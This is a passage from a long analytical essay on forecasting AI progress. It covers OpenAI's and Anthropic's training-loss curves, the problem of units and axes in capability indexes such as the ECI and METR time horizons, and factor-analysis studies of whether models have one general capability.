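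The numbers fit this account reasonably well. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to November 2026, the loss fell by a little over 0.11, or about 0.03 a year. That is only about one and a half times METR's rate for the years before the break. A forecaster who believed the recovery was a one-off would extend a line close to this slower one. If the limit is near, the steep line can't continue for long in any case. It would fall from 0.80 to 0.7 in under eight months and to 0.5 in under two years.

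Anthropic's figures offer a partial check, because Anthropic didn't have the same long plateau. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear, partly because the loss had kept falling in earlier years. This suggests that catching up explains some of OpenAI's break. It may not explain all of it, since Anthropic's newest internal model, from November 2026, also has a much lower loss than its predecessors, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

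Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute. That would help to show how much of the fall in loss comes from better methods and how much from larger budgets, which matters because a fall that depends on spending can last only as long as spending grows.

Part of the pattern could also come from how the loss was measured. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI acknowledges how little held-out text it used, and that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but raises a related problem. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for the change. If the new method packed the same code into 5% fewer tokens, the loss per token of a model that predicted the whole text equally well would rise from 0.91 to 0.96, enough to hide a real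 improvement of 0.05. This error could make the plateau after GPT-4 look flatter than it was, but it could not produce the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its method again.

### Loss and test scores moved at different times

Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, the MCI, has a break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. The test-based measures had started rising faster earlier, a change that Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dates to the reasoning models of 2024, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. Someone who followed only the loss would have seen stagnation during a period of rapid gains, and then a sharp acceleration while the indexes rose at about the same pace as before.

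Three METR researchers suggest why in a December 5 research note, summarized by Techkoll. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use a long output, for instance to work through a problem before answering. The indexes let models use output flexibly, so getting better at using long outputs can raise their scores while the base model's loss stays the same. The balance between these two abilities has varied across OpenAI's models. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and its research notes get less review than its reports.

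The hypothesis explains 2024 and 2025 well. For it to explain 2026, gains from longer outputs would have to slow down just as pretraining sped up. That would be quite a coincidence unless OpenAI moved staff and computing power from longer outputs to pretraining, which is possible.

### Kaplan's reply

Twelve days after Pachocki's post, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The curve runs from Claude 1, released in 2023, to three unreleased internal models. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees serious drawbacks in using it alone to set limits.

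For a forecaster, the most important limitation of training loss is that it doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares models' losses with their scores on the AECI, a capability index on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, as it does on the ECI. These figures come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 130 |
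| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses are not comparable because each company tests on its own code. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss but by 22 points on the index, which is more than a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year. GPT-4.5 predicts text clearly better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index.

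This is strong evidence against using loss to rank finished models. It is weaker evidence against Pachocki's claim about where intelligence comes from, because OpenAI trained o3 to reason at length and did not do the same for GPT-4.5. A fairer test would give both base models the same later training. The nearest comparison in the table is between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of which is a reasoning model. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower and its score is 10 points higher. But one pair can't establish how many points a given fall in loss adds. At that rate, the fall of about 0.1 since early 2026 would have added about 36 points, while the ECI record rose by only 21 in the year to November 2026.

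Kaplan also warns that developers can shift the loss by changing the mix of training data or the format of the evaluation. More code in the training data would probably lower the loss on OpenAI's test even if the model became no better at anything else. Under a limit, a company would instead want to raise the loss, which is easy. A developer could reserve a tenth of the probability at every step for a meaningless token that never occurs in real text. The probability of each correct token would fall to nine-tenths of what it was, so the loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. That would cancel roughly all of OpenAI's improvement since early 2026. Anyone who blocked the token would get the original model back, with all its abilities.

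A limit on loss could also push developers towards more RL, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. That shift would make loss less informative, because a growing share of progress would come from training that loss doesn't measure. Anthropic intends to follow several measures instead, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### How much progress the loss misses

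In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the missing share for open-weight models using 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text published after all the models' training data ended, and adjusted for their different tokenizers. Ivanov then used a linear formula to predict each finished model's ECI from its release date and its base model's loss.

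The formula explains 90% of the variation in the ECI. Among models with equal loss, those released a year later score 6.9 points higher (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that gain (interval 35 to 75%) came from something other than better prediction. The result was much the same whether loss was measured on code, web text or a mixture of other data. This partly addresses another of Ord's criticisms, that a test on code favors recent models because developers now train them on more code.

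The share may not apply to the leading closed models. Some open-weight developers may have trained more for benchmarks over time, which would raise the ECI at a given loss without a matching gain in ability. The share can also change. GPT-4o and o3 came out eleven months apart with almost the same loss, so nearly all of the 22-point gain between them came from something other than lower loss. In 2026, better base models probably accounted for much more of OpenAI's progress.

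Even with an accurate forecast of the loss, a forecaster would still have to translate it into capabilities. Pachocki's chart labels particular levels of loss with capabilities. From these labels, gw infers that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But OpenAI could add such labels only after seeing what the models did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. Nobody has yet published a tested way to predict what loss a model would need to automate AI research, or how much RL it would need as well.

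## The case against any single scale of progress

Training loss has exact units, but nobody knows whether a fall from 1.0 to 0.9 is as large an advance in capability as a fall from 0.9 to 0.8. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that every measure of AI progress has this problem. If Lewis is right, no chart can show whether progress is steady, exponential or slowing, because the shape of the line depends on the scale chosen for the vertical axis.

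### Order, distance and ratio

Suppose three runners set off at 10:00 and finish at 10:20, 10:22 and 10:40. Their places form an ordinal scale, which gives their order but not the gaps between them. The clock readings form an interval scale, on which equal differences represent equal amounts. The gap between the last two runners is 18 minutes, nine times the gap between the first two, but dividing 10:40 by 10:20 is meaningless. The running times of 20, 22 and 40 minutes form a ratio scale, which has a true zero, so we can divide them and find that the slowest runner took twice as long as the fastest.

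Claims about AI need different scales too:

| Claim | Scale it needs |
|---|---|
| Model A is more capable than model B | Ordinal |
| Progress was faster in 2025 than in 2023 | Interval |
| Models are twice as capable as a year ago | Ratio |

A score can have well-defined units and still be a poor measure of what people want to know. Someone who gets six questions out of ten right on a mathematics test has 50% more right answers than someone who gets four, but isn't 50% better at mathematics. Lewis divides the inference into two steps, from the score to the skill tested and from that skill to whatever people care about. Rough correlations at both steps are usually enough to rank two people or models, but comparing the sizes of gaps requires both steps to be almost exact. Sprint times measure running speed almost exactly, but no score comes close to measuring how good a footballer is that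 precisely.

### Raw scores and Elo ratings

Converting percentages to logits accounts for the floor and ceiling of a test, but it doesn't measure how much each gain matters. For an autopilot, almost all the value may lie in the last fraction of a percent of reliability. In science, a model that achieved a breakthrough in 1% of its attempts might transform a field, and later improvements might add much less.

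Elo ratings, developed for chess, look more promising. The chance that player A beats player B, leaving draws aside, is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400)),

where S_A and S_B are their ratings. A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning, for beginners and champions alike. Ratings can also be converted into strengths with a true zero, so that doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning. The same method works for tests if each question counts as an opponent. A model that scores 50% has even odds and one that scores 33% has odds of one to two, so the better model is twice as strong.

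Elo differences are meaningful, but they measure how often one competitor beats another, not how much better it is. Lewis gives the example of Alice, who is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice, while one who can detect only differences of 50% will choose almost at random. The Elo gap between Alice and Bob is therefore large with the first employer and tiny with the second, although the difference in their productivity is the same. Similarly, a model that beats another on 99.9% of coding problems isn't necessarily a thousand times better at coding.

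### What the ECI assumes about its tests

The ECI converts scores into capability with an S-shaped curve. On a test with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% is a gain of one unit, and going from 50% to 88% is a gain of two. A straight line fits the data about as well but would make the second gain only 1.65 times the first, so the size of the units is partly a modeling choice. Lewis considers this a minor problem because any reasonable curve gives much the same overall picture. Even the models' rank order correlates at about 0.97 with their ECI scores.

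Lewis's more serious objection is that the ECI assumes every test's curve has the same shape and differs only in position and steepness. Designers build tests to separate the models of their day, so the tests change along with the models. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have curves about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of older ones. Many also reward multi-step reasoning, which the newer models are best at. Part of the ECI's acceleration in 2024 could therefore come from a change in the tests.

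METR's task suite similarly shifts from very short tasks to longer ones as models improve. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, growth in the time horizon would speed up at that shift even if models improved at a constant rate. The ECI and the time horizon would then agree about 2024 because they share a flaw, so their agreement would be weaker confirmation than it seems.

Lewis calls this evidence "far from conclusive", which seems right. The newer tests may be better at separating models, a difference the formula already allows for. Older tests may also look less steep because most of the models tested on them scored near the ceiling.

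### Why one chart is straight and the other curves upward

Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons and fitted the formula

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58),

where C is capability. It explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The rows below are 0.55 units apart, which is about a year of progress at the frontier.

| Capability | Time horizon | Doublings since the first row |
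|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 3 minutes | 0 |
| 2.10 | 24 minutes | 2.9 |
| 2.65 | 3 hours | 5.9 |
| 3.20 | 23 hours | 8.8 |

Each equal step in capability multiplies the horizon by 7.6. On a chart, the left and right columns each form a straight line, while the middle column curves sharply upward. This is why Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the horizon when it looks for changes in trend. The contrast between "linear" progress on the ECI and "exponential" progress on METR's chart comes from their different axes, not from different views of AI.

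Lewis thinks neither axis measures capability itself. The best argument for measuring progress in plain minutes is that employers pay for labor by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might be worth about twice as much. But Lewis puts the 50% horizon at 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If every added minute were an equal advance, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

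Lewis suggests that the exponential trend arises partly because the time a person needs seems to multiply as tasks get harder, so steady gains in a model's ability would appear as exponential growth in the length of the tasks it can do. This is plausible and fits the large gap METR found between contractors' and maintainers' times on the same work. The comparison between two versions of Claude is less persuasive, because it relies on a feeling that the improvement can't have been that large, and Lewis admits that such feelings may also follow a logarithmic scale.

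### What an average can hide

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Vaintrob, 2026) makes a related case against combining tests. Lizka Vaintrob describes the post as rough and claims no expertise in statistics, but simple arithmetic is enough to check Vaintrob's two main worries.

Vaintrob suggests that 20 benchmarks showing the same trend might amount to only about three data points, because people choose and design benchmarks in similar ways. If the errors of n tests are equally large and have an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as precise as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent tests. A correlation of just 0.3 would make 20 tests count as about three, and the 59 benchmarks in the public ECI count as 3.2. Adding more tests of the same kind would hardly help, but adding a different kind would. Nobody has measured the correlation of these errors, so Vaintrob's figure of three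 is an illustration.

Averaging can also hide useful information. Suppose an index averages ten tests, and one of them measures how well models design AI experiments. If the score on that test rises from 10% to 90% and the others don't change, the average rises by eight points. A forecaster who saw only the index would record an ordinary improvement and miss a development that could change the forecast.

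A single benchmark score can similarly hide what kind of progress a model has made. Vaintrob gives the example of FrontierMath, treated as a set of 300 problems. A gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved problems, which could reflect a broad improvement in mathematical ability or one new skill that solves 60 similar problems. To find out which, someone has to look at the problems themselves, which means using the benchmark more as a collection of test cases than as a scale.

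Vaintrob therefore recommends following named milestones, such as the first time a model can do a particular piece of work, or sets of narrow benchmarks without merging their scores into one number. A milestone needs no units, but it gives little warning, since a model that fails completely and a model that nearly succeeds both count as "not yet". As a partial remedy, Vaintrob suggests splitting an important ability into many fairly independent prerequisites and counting how many prerequisites models have mastered. If models have mastered 12 of 20, the target is probably closer than when they had mastered four. This works only if models acquire the prerequisites in a fairly random order. If they learn the easy ones first, the last two could take longer than the first 18.

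Vaintrob is less strict than Lewis about units and is fairly comfortable with time horizons, because they estimate something that exists outside the test. But Vaintrob advises against extending trend lines on ordinary benchmarks at all, and the argument about units doesn't justify going that far.

### Forecasts that don't need equal units

Forecasters can predict when models will reach a certain score if the pattern in past scores continues, even if the scale's units are unequal. The table shows horizons of 24 minutes and 3 hours, one year apart. A straight line through them on a logarithmic scale reaches 23 hours after one more year, while a straight line in plain minutes takes more than seven. A forecaster can choose between the scales without a theory of capability by checking which line fits the earlier data. Extended back one year, the logarithmic line gives the correct 3 minutes, while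 the line in minutes gives about minus two hours.

One reader of Vaintrob's post asked for a counterexample in which someone had rescaled an axis so that past data fell on a straight line, but later data did not. That is the right test, because a forecaster can use a rescaled axis as long as it keeps predicting well.

Lewis accepts that extrapolating a measure to a threshold is "fine in itself", but adds that the argument then depends entirely on the threshold. A forecaster who predicts a one-month horizon by a certain date still has to show that a one-month horizon would transform anything. The objection is fair, but it concerns the choice of threshold, so even a scale with perfectly equal units wouldn't answer it.

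Comparisons of time also stay the same however the scale is stretched, as long as the order of the models doesn't change. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, a level that the frontier had passed in early March with GPT-5.4 Pro, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind. Noise is a bigger problem here than units, since Kimi K3's 90% interval corresponds to a lag of anywhere from under three months to about seven.

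Comparing the size of two advances requires a scale with equal units. Forecasters need such a scale to say whether GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by more than GPT-4 improved on GPT-3, or to claim that models are halfway to automating research. Lewis's argument is strongest against these claims, and forecasters should avoid them or show that they hold on several reasonable scales.

### What the defenders say

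Epoch AI says the ECI is linear, but warns that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. It also says a steeper slope means faster progress, which Lewis denies. Epoch has no independent way to prove that its units are equal. Even if they aren't, a steeper slope matters to a forecaster because it means models are reaching levels of the index earlier than the old trend implied.

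Ho and colleagues point out that many uses of their scores don't depend on interpreting them intuitively. For example, they estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. This estimate is about compute, so in principle it requires only a way to tell when two models are equally capable. In practice, it also relies on their rough formula linking capability to compute.

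One commenter on Lewis's post replied that basically everyone working on these metrics already agrees with its criticisms. Another said temperature once posed a similar problem. Different kinds of thermometer agree at their calibration points but can disagree in between, and one degree is much harder to achieve near absolute zero than at room temperature. Scientists dealt with this by testing whether their measurements predicted the outcomes they needed. Lewis hopes for something similar in AI but doubts it will come soon, because AI has few fixed points like the freezing and boiling points of water.

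Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option because money at least has a clear meaning. A commenter replied that, on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years. That extrapolation is absurd even though dollars have a true zero and equal units.

### Starting from a question

If no single scale will do, a forecaster can decide what they need to know and then look for a benchmark that bears on it. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) is organized this way. Its questions are whether AI can:

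- do whole jobs
- progress in the areas where people expect large economic effects
- carry out AI research
- learn from experience during use
- come up with new ideas

The others concern how consistent the gap is between leading and trailing developers, why benchmark scores rise together, how much models benefit from thinking longer, and how far reinforcement learning carries over to new domains.

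For whole jobs, Epoch points to the Remote Labor Index and to MirrorCode, in which models build large software packages from scratch. It also likes Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and runs. For learning during use, Epoch built EBR-bench, in which a model plays a long strategy board game repeatedly. By August 2026, models played reasonably well from the start but improved little, if at all, with practice. Learning during use matters because tests before release can't put a limit on what a model can do if it keeps learning afterwards. Measuring it doesn't require equal units either, because early games are simply compared with late ones.

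Epoch's FrontierMath: Open Problems is a set of unsolved problems chosen because they might require an original insight. Each solution is a milestone that mathematicians can examine for themselves.

This approach makes a result much easier to interpret, but the benchmarks are new and most have short records. They are better at showing whether AI can do something yet than at predicting when it will.

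A benchmark also needs construct validity, meaning it has to measure what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test that reuses questions from a competition that bans calculators. The competition's organizers chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score on the test wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

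Bean and colleagues searched the proceedings of leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2024 and had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers accepted fairly modest evidence, such as an argument that the design captured what users want. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

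The reviewers had to make many judgment calls, and their agreement on a sample of papers reviewed twice was only moderate. The review also stops before most of the benchmarks that forecasters now use appeared. Still, it suggests that before extending any curve, a forecaster can usefully check whether the designers compared their test with a more realistic setting, as only 31.2% of the papers did.

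## Whether AI has one general capability or several

When forecasters can't compare test scores with performance on realistic work, they often assume that a model that improves on most tests will also improve at tasks the tests leave out. This is reasonable if one general capability drives nearly all scores, and a forecaster could then use a broad index to predict progress in programming, law or experimental design. But if models have several abilities that developers must improve separately, the index could rise for years while the ability that matters most for transformative AI hardly changed.

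### How factor analysis works

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single general intelligence was the reason. Psychologists look for such hidden causes with factor analysis, which starts from the correlations between tests. Researchers now apply it to AI by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests.

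The simplest version has one factor:

z = λ × g + e.

Here z is a model's score on a test, in standard deviations above or below the average model, and g is its general ability on the same kind of scale. The loading λ measures how closely scores on the test track general ability, and e is the part of the score specific to that test. If this formula is right, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings.

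Suppose two programming tests each have a loading of 0.9 on a general factor, and a law exam has a loading of 0.8. If that factor alone explained the correlations, the programming tests would correlate at 0.81 with each other and at 0.72 with the law exam. If the programming tests instead correlate at 0.95, they share something that general ability doesn't explain, and an analyst might add a second factor for programming.

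Analysts also ask how much of the variation in scores the first factor explains. If every pair of 12 tests correlates at r, the largest component accounts for (1 + 11r) / 12 of the total variation. In people, mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and a general factor explains 40 to 50% of the variation (Ilić and Gignac, 2023, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*). AI benchmarks usually correlate much more strongly.

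A large first factor doesn't prove that models have one underlying ability, because the models in a sample usually come from different years. Suppose developers improve programming and legal skills through entirely separate work, and both scores rise by 10 points a year. Each model's two scores vary independently around these trends, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The scores would then have a correlation of 0.89 across models from five successive years, but zero among models from the same year.

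### One dominant factor in 2026

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether AI has one general capability or several, using the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of July 6, 2026. The data cover 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one setting, such as high reasoning effort, so one model can appear several times. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval, are meant to represent paid work or the use of software tools, and Zhu calls these "economic." The main results use only the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks.

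The benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.79, and the largest component explained 79.4% of the variation. To decide how many factors were real, Zhu used parallel analysis, which compares each component with what random numbers in a table of the same size would produce. The first component had a size of 9.53, on a scale where the average component is 1, and random data rarely produced a first component above 1.79. The second had a size of 0.91, below its random threshold of 1.57, so by this rule the data contain one factor.

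Zhu also extracted three factors to see how far the first outweighed the others. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks had in common. Release date alone explained about half of the differences in models' scores on that factor (R² of 0.505). When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark and repeated the analysis, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%. The size of that drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 points to a drop of 33. When the analysis used one entry per model instead of one per configuration, the drop was 24 points.

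So part of the general factor arises because newer models are better at everything, as in the example of programming and law. A large part seems to remain among models of similar age, though 96 configurations are too few to estimate precisely how much.

The economic benchmarks didn't form a factor of their own. When Zhu forced the analysis to use three factors, they grouped together, but the group also included a test of broad knowledge and a set of hard programming tasks that Zhu had not classed as economic. If that group is real, it seems to reflect skill at long tasks with tools more than economic value.

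### Why several factors can still predict better

Zhu then tested whether the other 11 benchmarks could predict a model's score on an economic benchmark. A plain average of the 11 explained 77% of the variation in scores among models held out of the fit, and three factors explained slightly more, 81%. Using three factors instead of the average reduced the squared error by 0.037 squared standard deviations (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055).

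This result is compatible with the finding of a single factor because the two tests have different thresholds. Parallel analysis counts a second factor only if it is larger than chance would produce in the whole table, which is a hard threshold to meet with 96 rows. Much weaker extra structure can still improve a prediction. The second component here accounted for about 8% of the variation, which was too little to count as a factor by Zhu's rule but enough to improve the predictions a little.

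The improvement is also small in practice. The typical error fell from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations, which would be a drop from about 7.1 to 6.5 percentage points on a test where models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points.

The gain also depends on the prediction method. It appeared with two linear methods, which add up weighted inputs. With two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups, using three factors raised the squared error by 0.18 and 0.23, far more than it fell with the linear methods. The tree methods were already less accurate and probably had too few models to learn from, so the linear result deserves more weight. But Zhu's plan, which set the hypotheses and thresholds in advance, did not specify a prediction method.

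Using three factors helped just as much with the other eight benchmarks as with the economic ones, so the gain does not show that economic benchmarks measure something special. When Zhu predicted one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the inputs. Zhu did not test how well exams alone predict performance on paid work, which a forecaster would need to know to go from one to the other.

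Even with one dominant factor, the choice of tests affects the distances between models, which forecasters rely on when they extend a trend. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a study of AI prices, fitted one capability scale to 4,605 scores and then dropped six benchmarks that showed signs of contamination. The models' ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998. But the estimated yearly fall in the price of a given capability, which also depends on those distances, shrank by 0.40 to 0.51 in logarithms under two of three statistical treatments. That is a large change, since Zhu's estimates of the fall range from 0.34 to 0.89.

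### Why researchers have counted one, three and eight factors

Earlier studies disagree about the number of factors. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor and a smaller one that combined specialist knowledge with reading and writing. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three: reasoning, comprehension and text prediction. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgment, and graduate-level reasoning.

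| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | How they settled the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 smaller | Tested a structure borrowed from human psychology |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | Balanced fit against simplicity |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | Size above 1, and 85% of variation explained |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | Parallel analysis |

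Some of the disagreement comes from the rule used to decide how many factors to keep. In Zhu's data, the first component explains 79% of the variation and the first two explain 87%. A rule that adds factors until they explain 85% would therefore keep two, while parallel analysis keeps one. Another common criterion, which favors adding any factor that improves the fit enough, keeps four. Maimon and colleagues say they don't claim to have found the one correct number.

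The factors a study finds also depend on which tests it includes. Burnell and colleagues included several direct measures of how well a model predicts text, and these formed a separate factor that couldn't have been found without them. Models trained to follow instructions tended to do worse on that factor (correlation −0.50) but better on reasoning (+0.44), an early sign of the gap between training loss and finished ability that Kaplan later described at Anthropic. The statistical fit was poor, though, as one would expect from 29 models, most of them variants of GPT-3 and its contemporaries.

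The *ADELE technical blog* cites conflicts like these as a sign that researchers have not met the method's requirements, which include a set of tests covering most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists needed decades to assemble such a set for people. Analysts of AI mostly use whatever scores developers and leaderboards publish. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation across 156 models. It attributes this partly to a flaw in the ten benchmarks, since many of them measure the same thing.

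The general factor may also be weakening, though the evidence is thin. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) followed four benchmarks over time and found that the first component's share of the variation fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer reads this as a possible sign of specialization but acknowledges that the later group has only four models. With four models and four unrelated tests, the first component would account for more than half of the variation on average, so the 64% is hard to interpret. Most of the four benchmarks were also close to saturation by then, which lowers correlations because the remaining differences between models are mostly noise.

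### "Claudiness"

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for what remains in benchmark scores after removing general capability. Burnham used the data behind the ECI, limited to benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half of the variation and had positive weights on all its main benchmarks. That share is smaller than in Zhu's data, perhaps because Burnham's benchmarks are more varied and because Burnham had to estimate many missing scores from similar models.

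A second component was borderline statistically significant. It gave positive weight to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague of Burnham's associated the pattern with Anthropic's Claude. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

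Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the errors of their formula, which predicts a model's benchmark scores from one number for its overall capability. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the companies optimize for different things.

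These differences are small compared with the general trend, but they are relevant to why the trend exists. Burnham describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and anything that raises it makes them better at everything. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve each ability.

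Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and did not get exceptional mathematical ability as a by-product. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data suggests the same, but it isn't conclusive, because a developer might buy data for one industry and find that the training helps in others too. A better test would be a benchmark of something unusual that no developer had trained for, but outsiders don't know what models were trained on.

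For a forecaster, the two worlds differ most on tasks that developers neglect. In the deep world, an index that rises on mathematics and coding also predicts gains in tasks like running a farm, while in the contingent world it does so only if someone pays for the training. Forecasting the automation of AI research is relatively safe, because AI companies want it badly and would pay for it in either world. A forecast that AI will soon do most other work depends much more on which world we are in.

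### People don't fit on the same line

A single factor describes how models differ from one another, but it doesn't necessarily describe how they differ from people. Most people score almost perfectly on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, while many models have shown the opposite pattern, so no single scale can rank people and those models correctly on both tests.

An August 2026 extension of the ECI uses four scales and includes nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The scales roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. Together they predict held-out scores much better than a single scale does. By the extension's estimates, the best models had passed every human group on scientific knowledge by that summer and were about level with skilled generalists on agent work.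 On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not experts.

The four scales give different dates for AI overtaking people, whereas a single index would give one date that might be wrong for all four. But the extension depends heavily on assumptions because only 6% of the possible scores exist. One is that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill. Even with that assumption, four of the ten runs of the calculation placed the human groups differently, mainly on agent work. These differences moved some forecasts by months and others by years.

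### Predicting agents from exams

A forecaster can test directly whether general scores predict performance on particular tasks, however many factors there are. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) did this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, before the first reasoning models appeared. They collected scores for 77 models on eight common benchmarks. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three explained about 97%. Within each family of models, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute.

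They then used the three components to predict how well models would perform as agents on two collections of multi-step tasks. They fitted the relationship on weaker models and held out the top tenth. The predictions for GPT-4 were accurate, although it scored well above any model in the fit. The test was small, with only GPT-4 and Claude 2 held out on one collection and only GPT-4 on the other.

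The predictions also depended on more than general ability, since programming scores had a large share of the weight on both collections. A forecaster using only a general average would have overrated a model that was strong in everything except code.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) uses the idea to forecast benchmark scores for specific dates. It compares six methods. Two predict the benchmark score directly from release date or training compute. The other four first predict a general measure, either the first component or a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. They then convert that measure into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve.

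They tested each route on 38 models and six exams by fitting it to earlier models and predicting later ones. These are the average errors for frontier models, in percentage points:

| General measure used on the way | Starting from release date | Starting from compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| First component | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Using release date to predict the first component, then converting that to a benchmark score, gave about a third less error than predicting the score directly from release date. One likely reason is that the conversion step can use data from every model, while a direct forecast can use only the few frontier models. The evidence is limited because some test periods covered only two months.

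In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used the Elo route to forecast agents' scores in January 2026, because nearly every frontier model had a rating. They made a cautious forecast based on a simple set-up and a bolder one based on the best published results:

| Benchmark | Simple set-up | Best set-up |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering, expert = 1) | 0.73 | – |

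On SWE-bench Verified, the best score was 80.9% when OpenAI withdrew its support in February 2026, so the bolder forecast was about six points too high. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 87% in April, about three months late. That is a good result for a forecast made eleven months ahead, and the error may be due more to flaws in the benchmark than to slower AI progress. Pimpale and colleagues assumed that scores could reach 100%, but about 16% of the problems were faulty. They had expected reasoning models to make their forecasts too cautious, but on this benchmark the bolder forecast was too high.

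The gap between the two set-ups is a bigger problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62% with the best public software and about 33% with the paper's simple software. Using the simple software also moved the forecast date for a score of 90% from March 2026 to January 2028. A general measure can help predict how capable a model will be, but not how much effort people will put into getting the most out of it.

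### Converting the index into hours

Ho and colleagues ran a similar check on their formula for converting capability into METR's time horizons. They fitted it to about 60% of the models that had both measures and used it to predict the time horizons of the rest. Predictions from the index had an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for predictions from GPQA Diamond alone.

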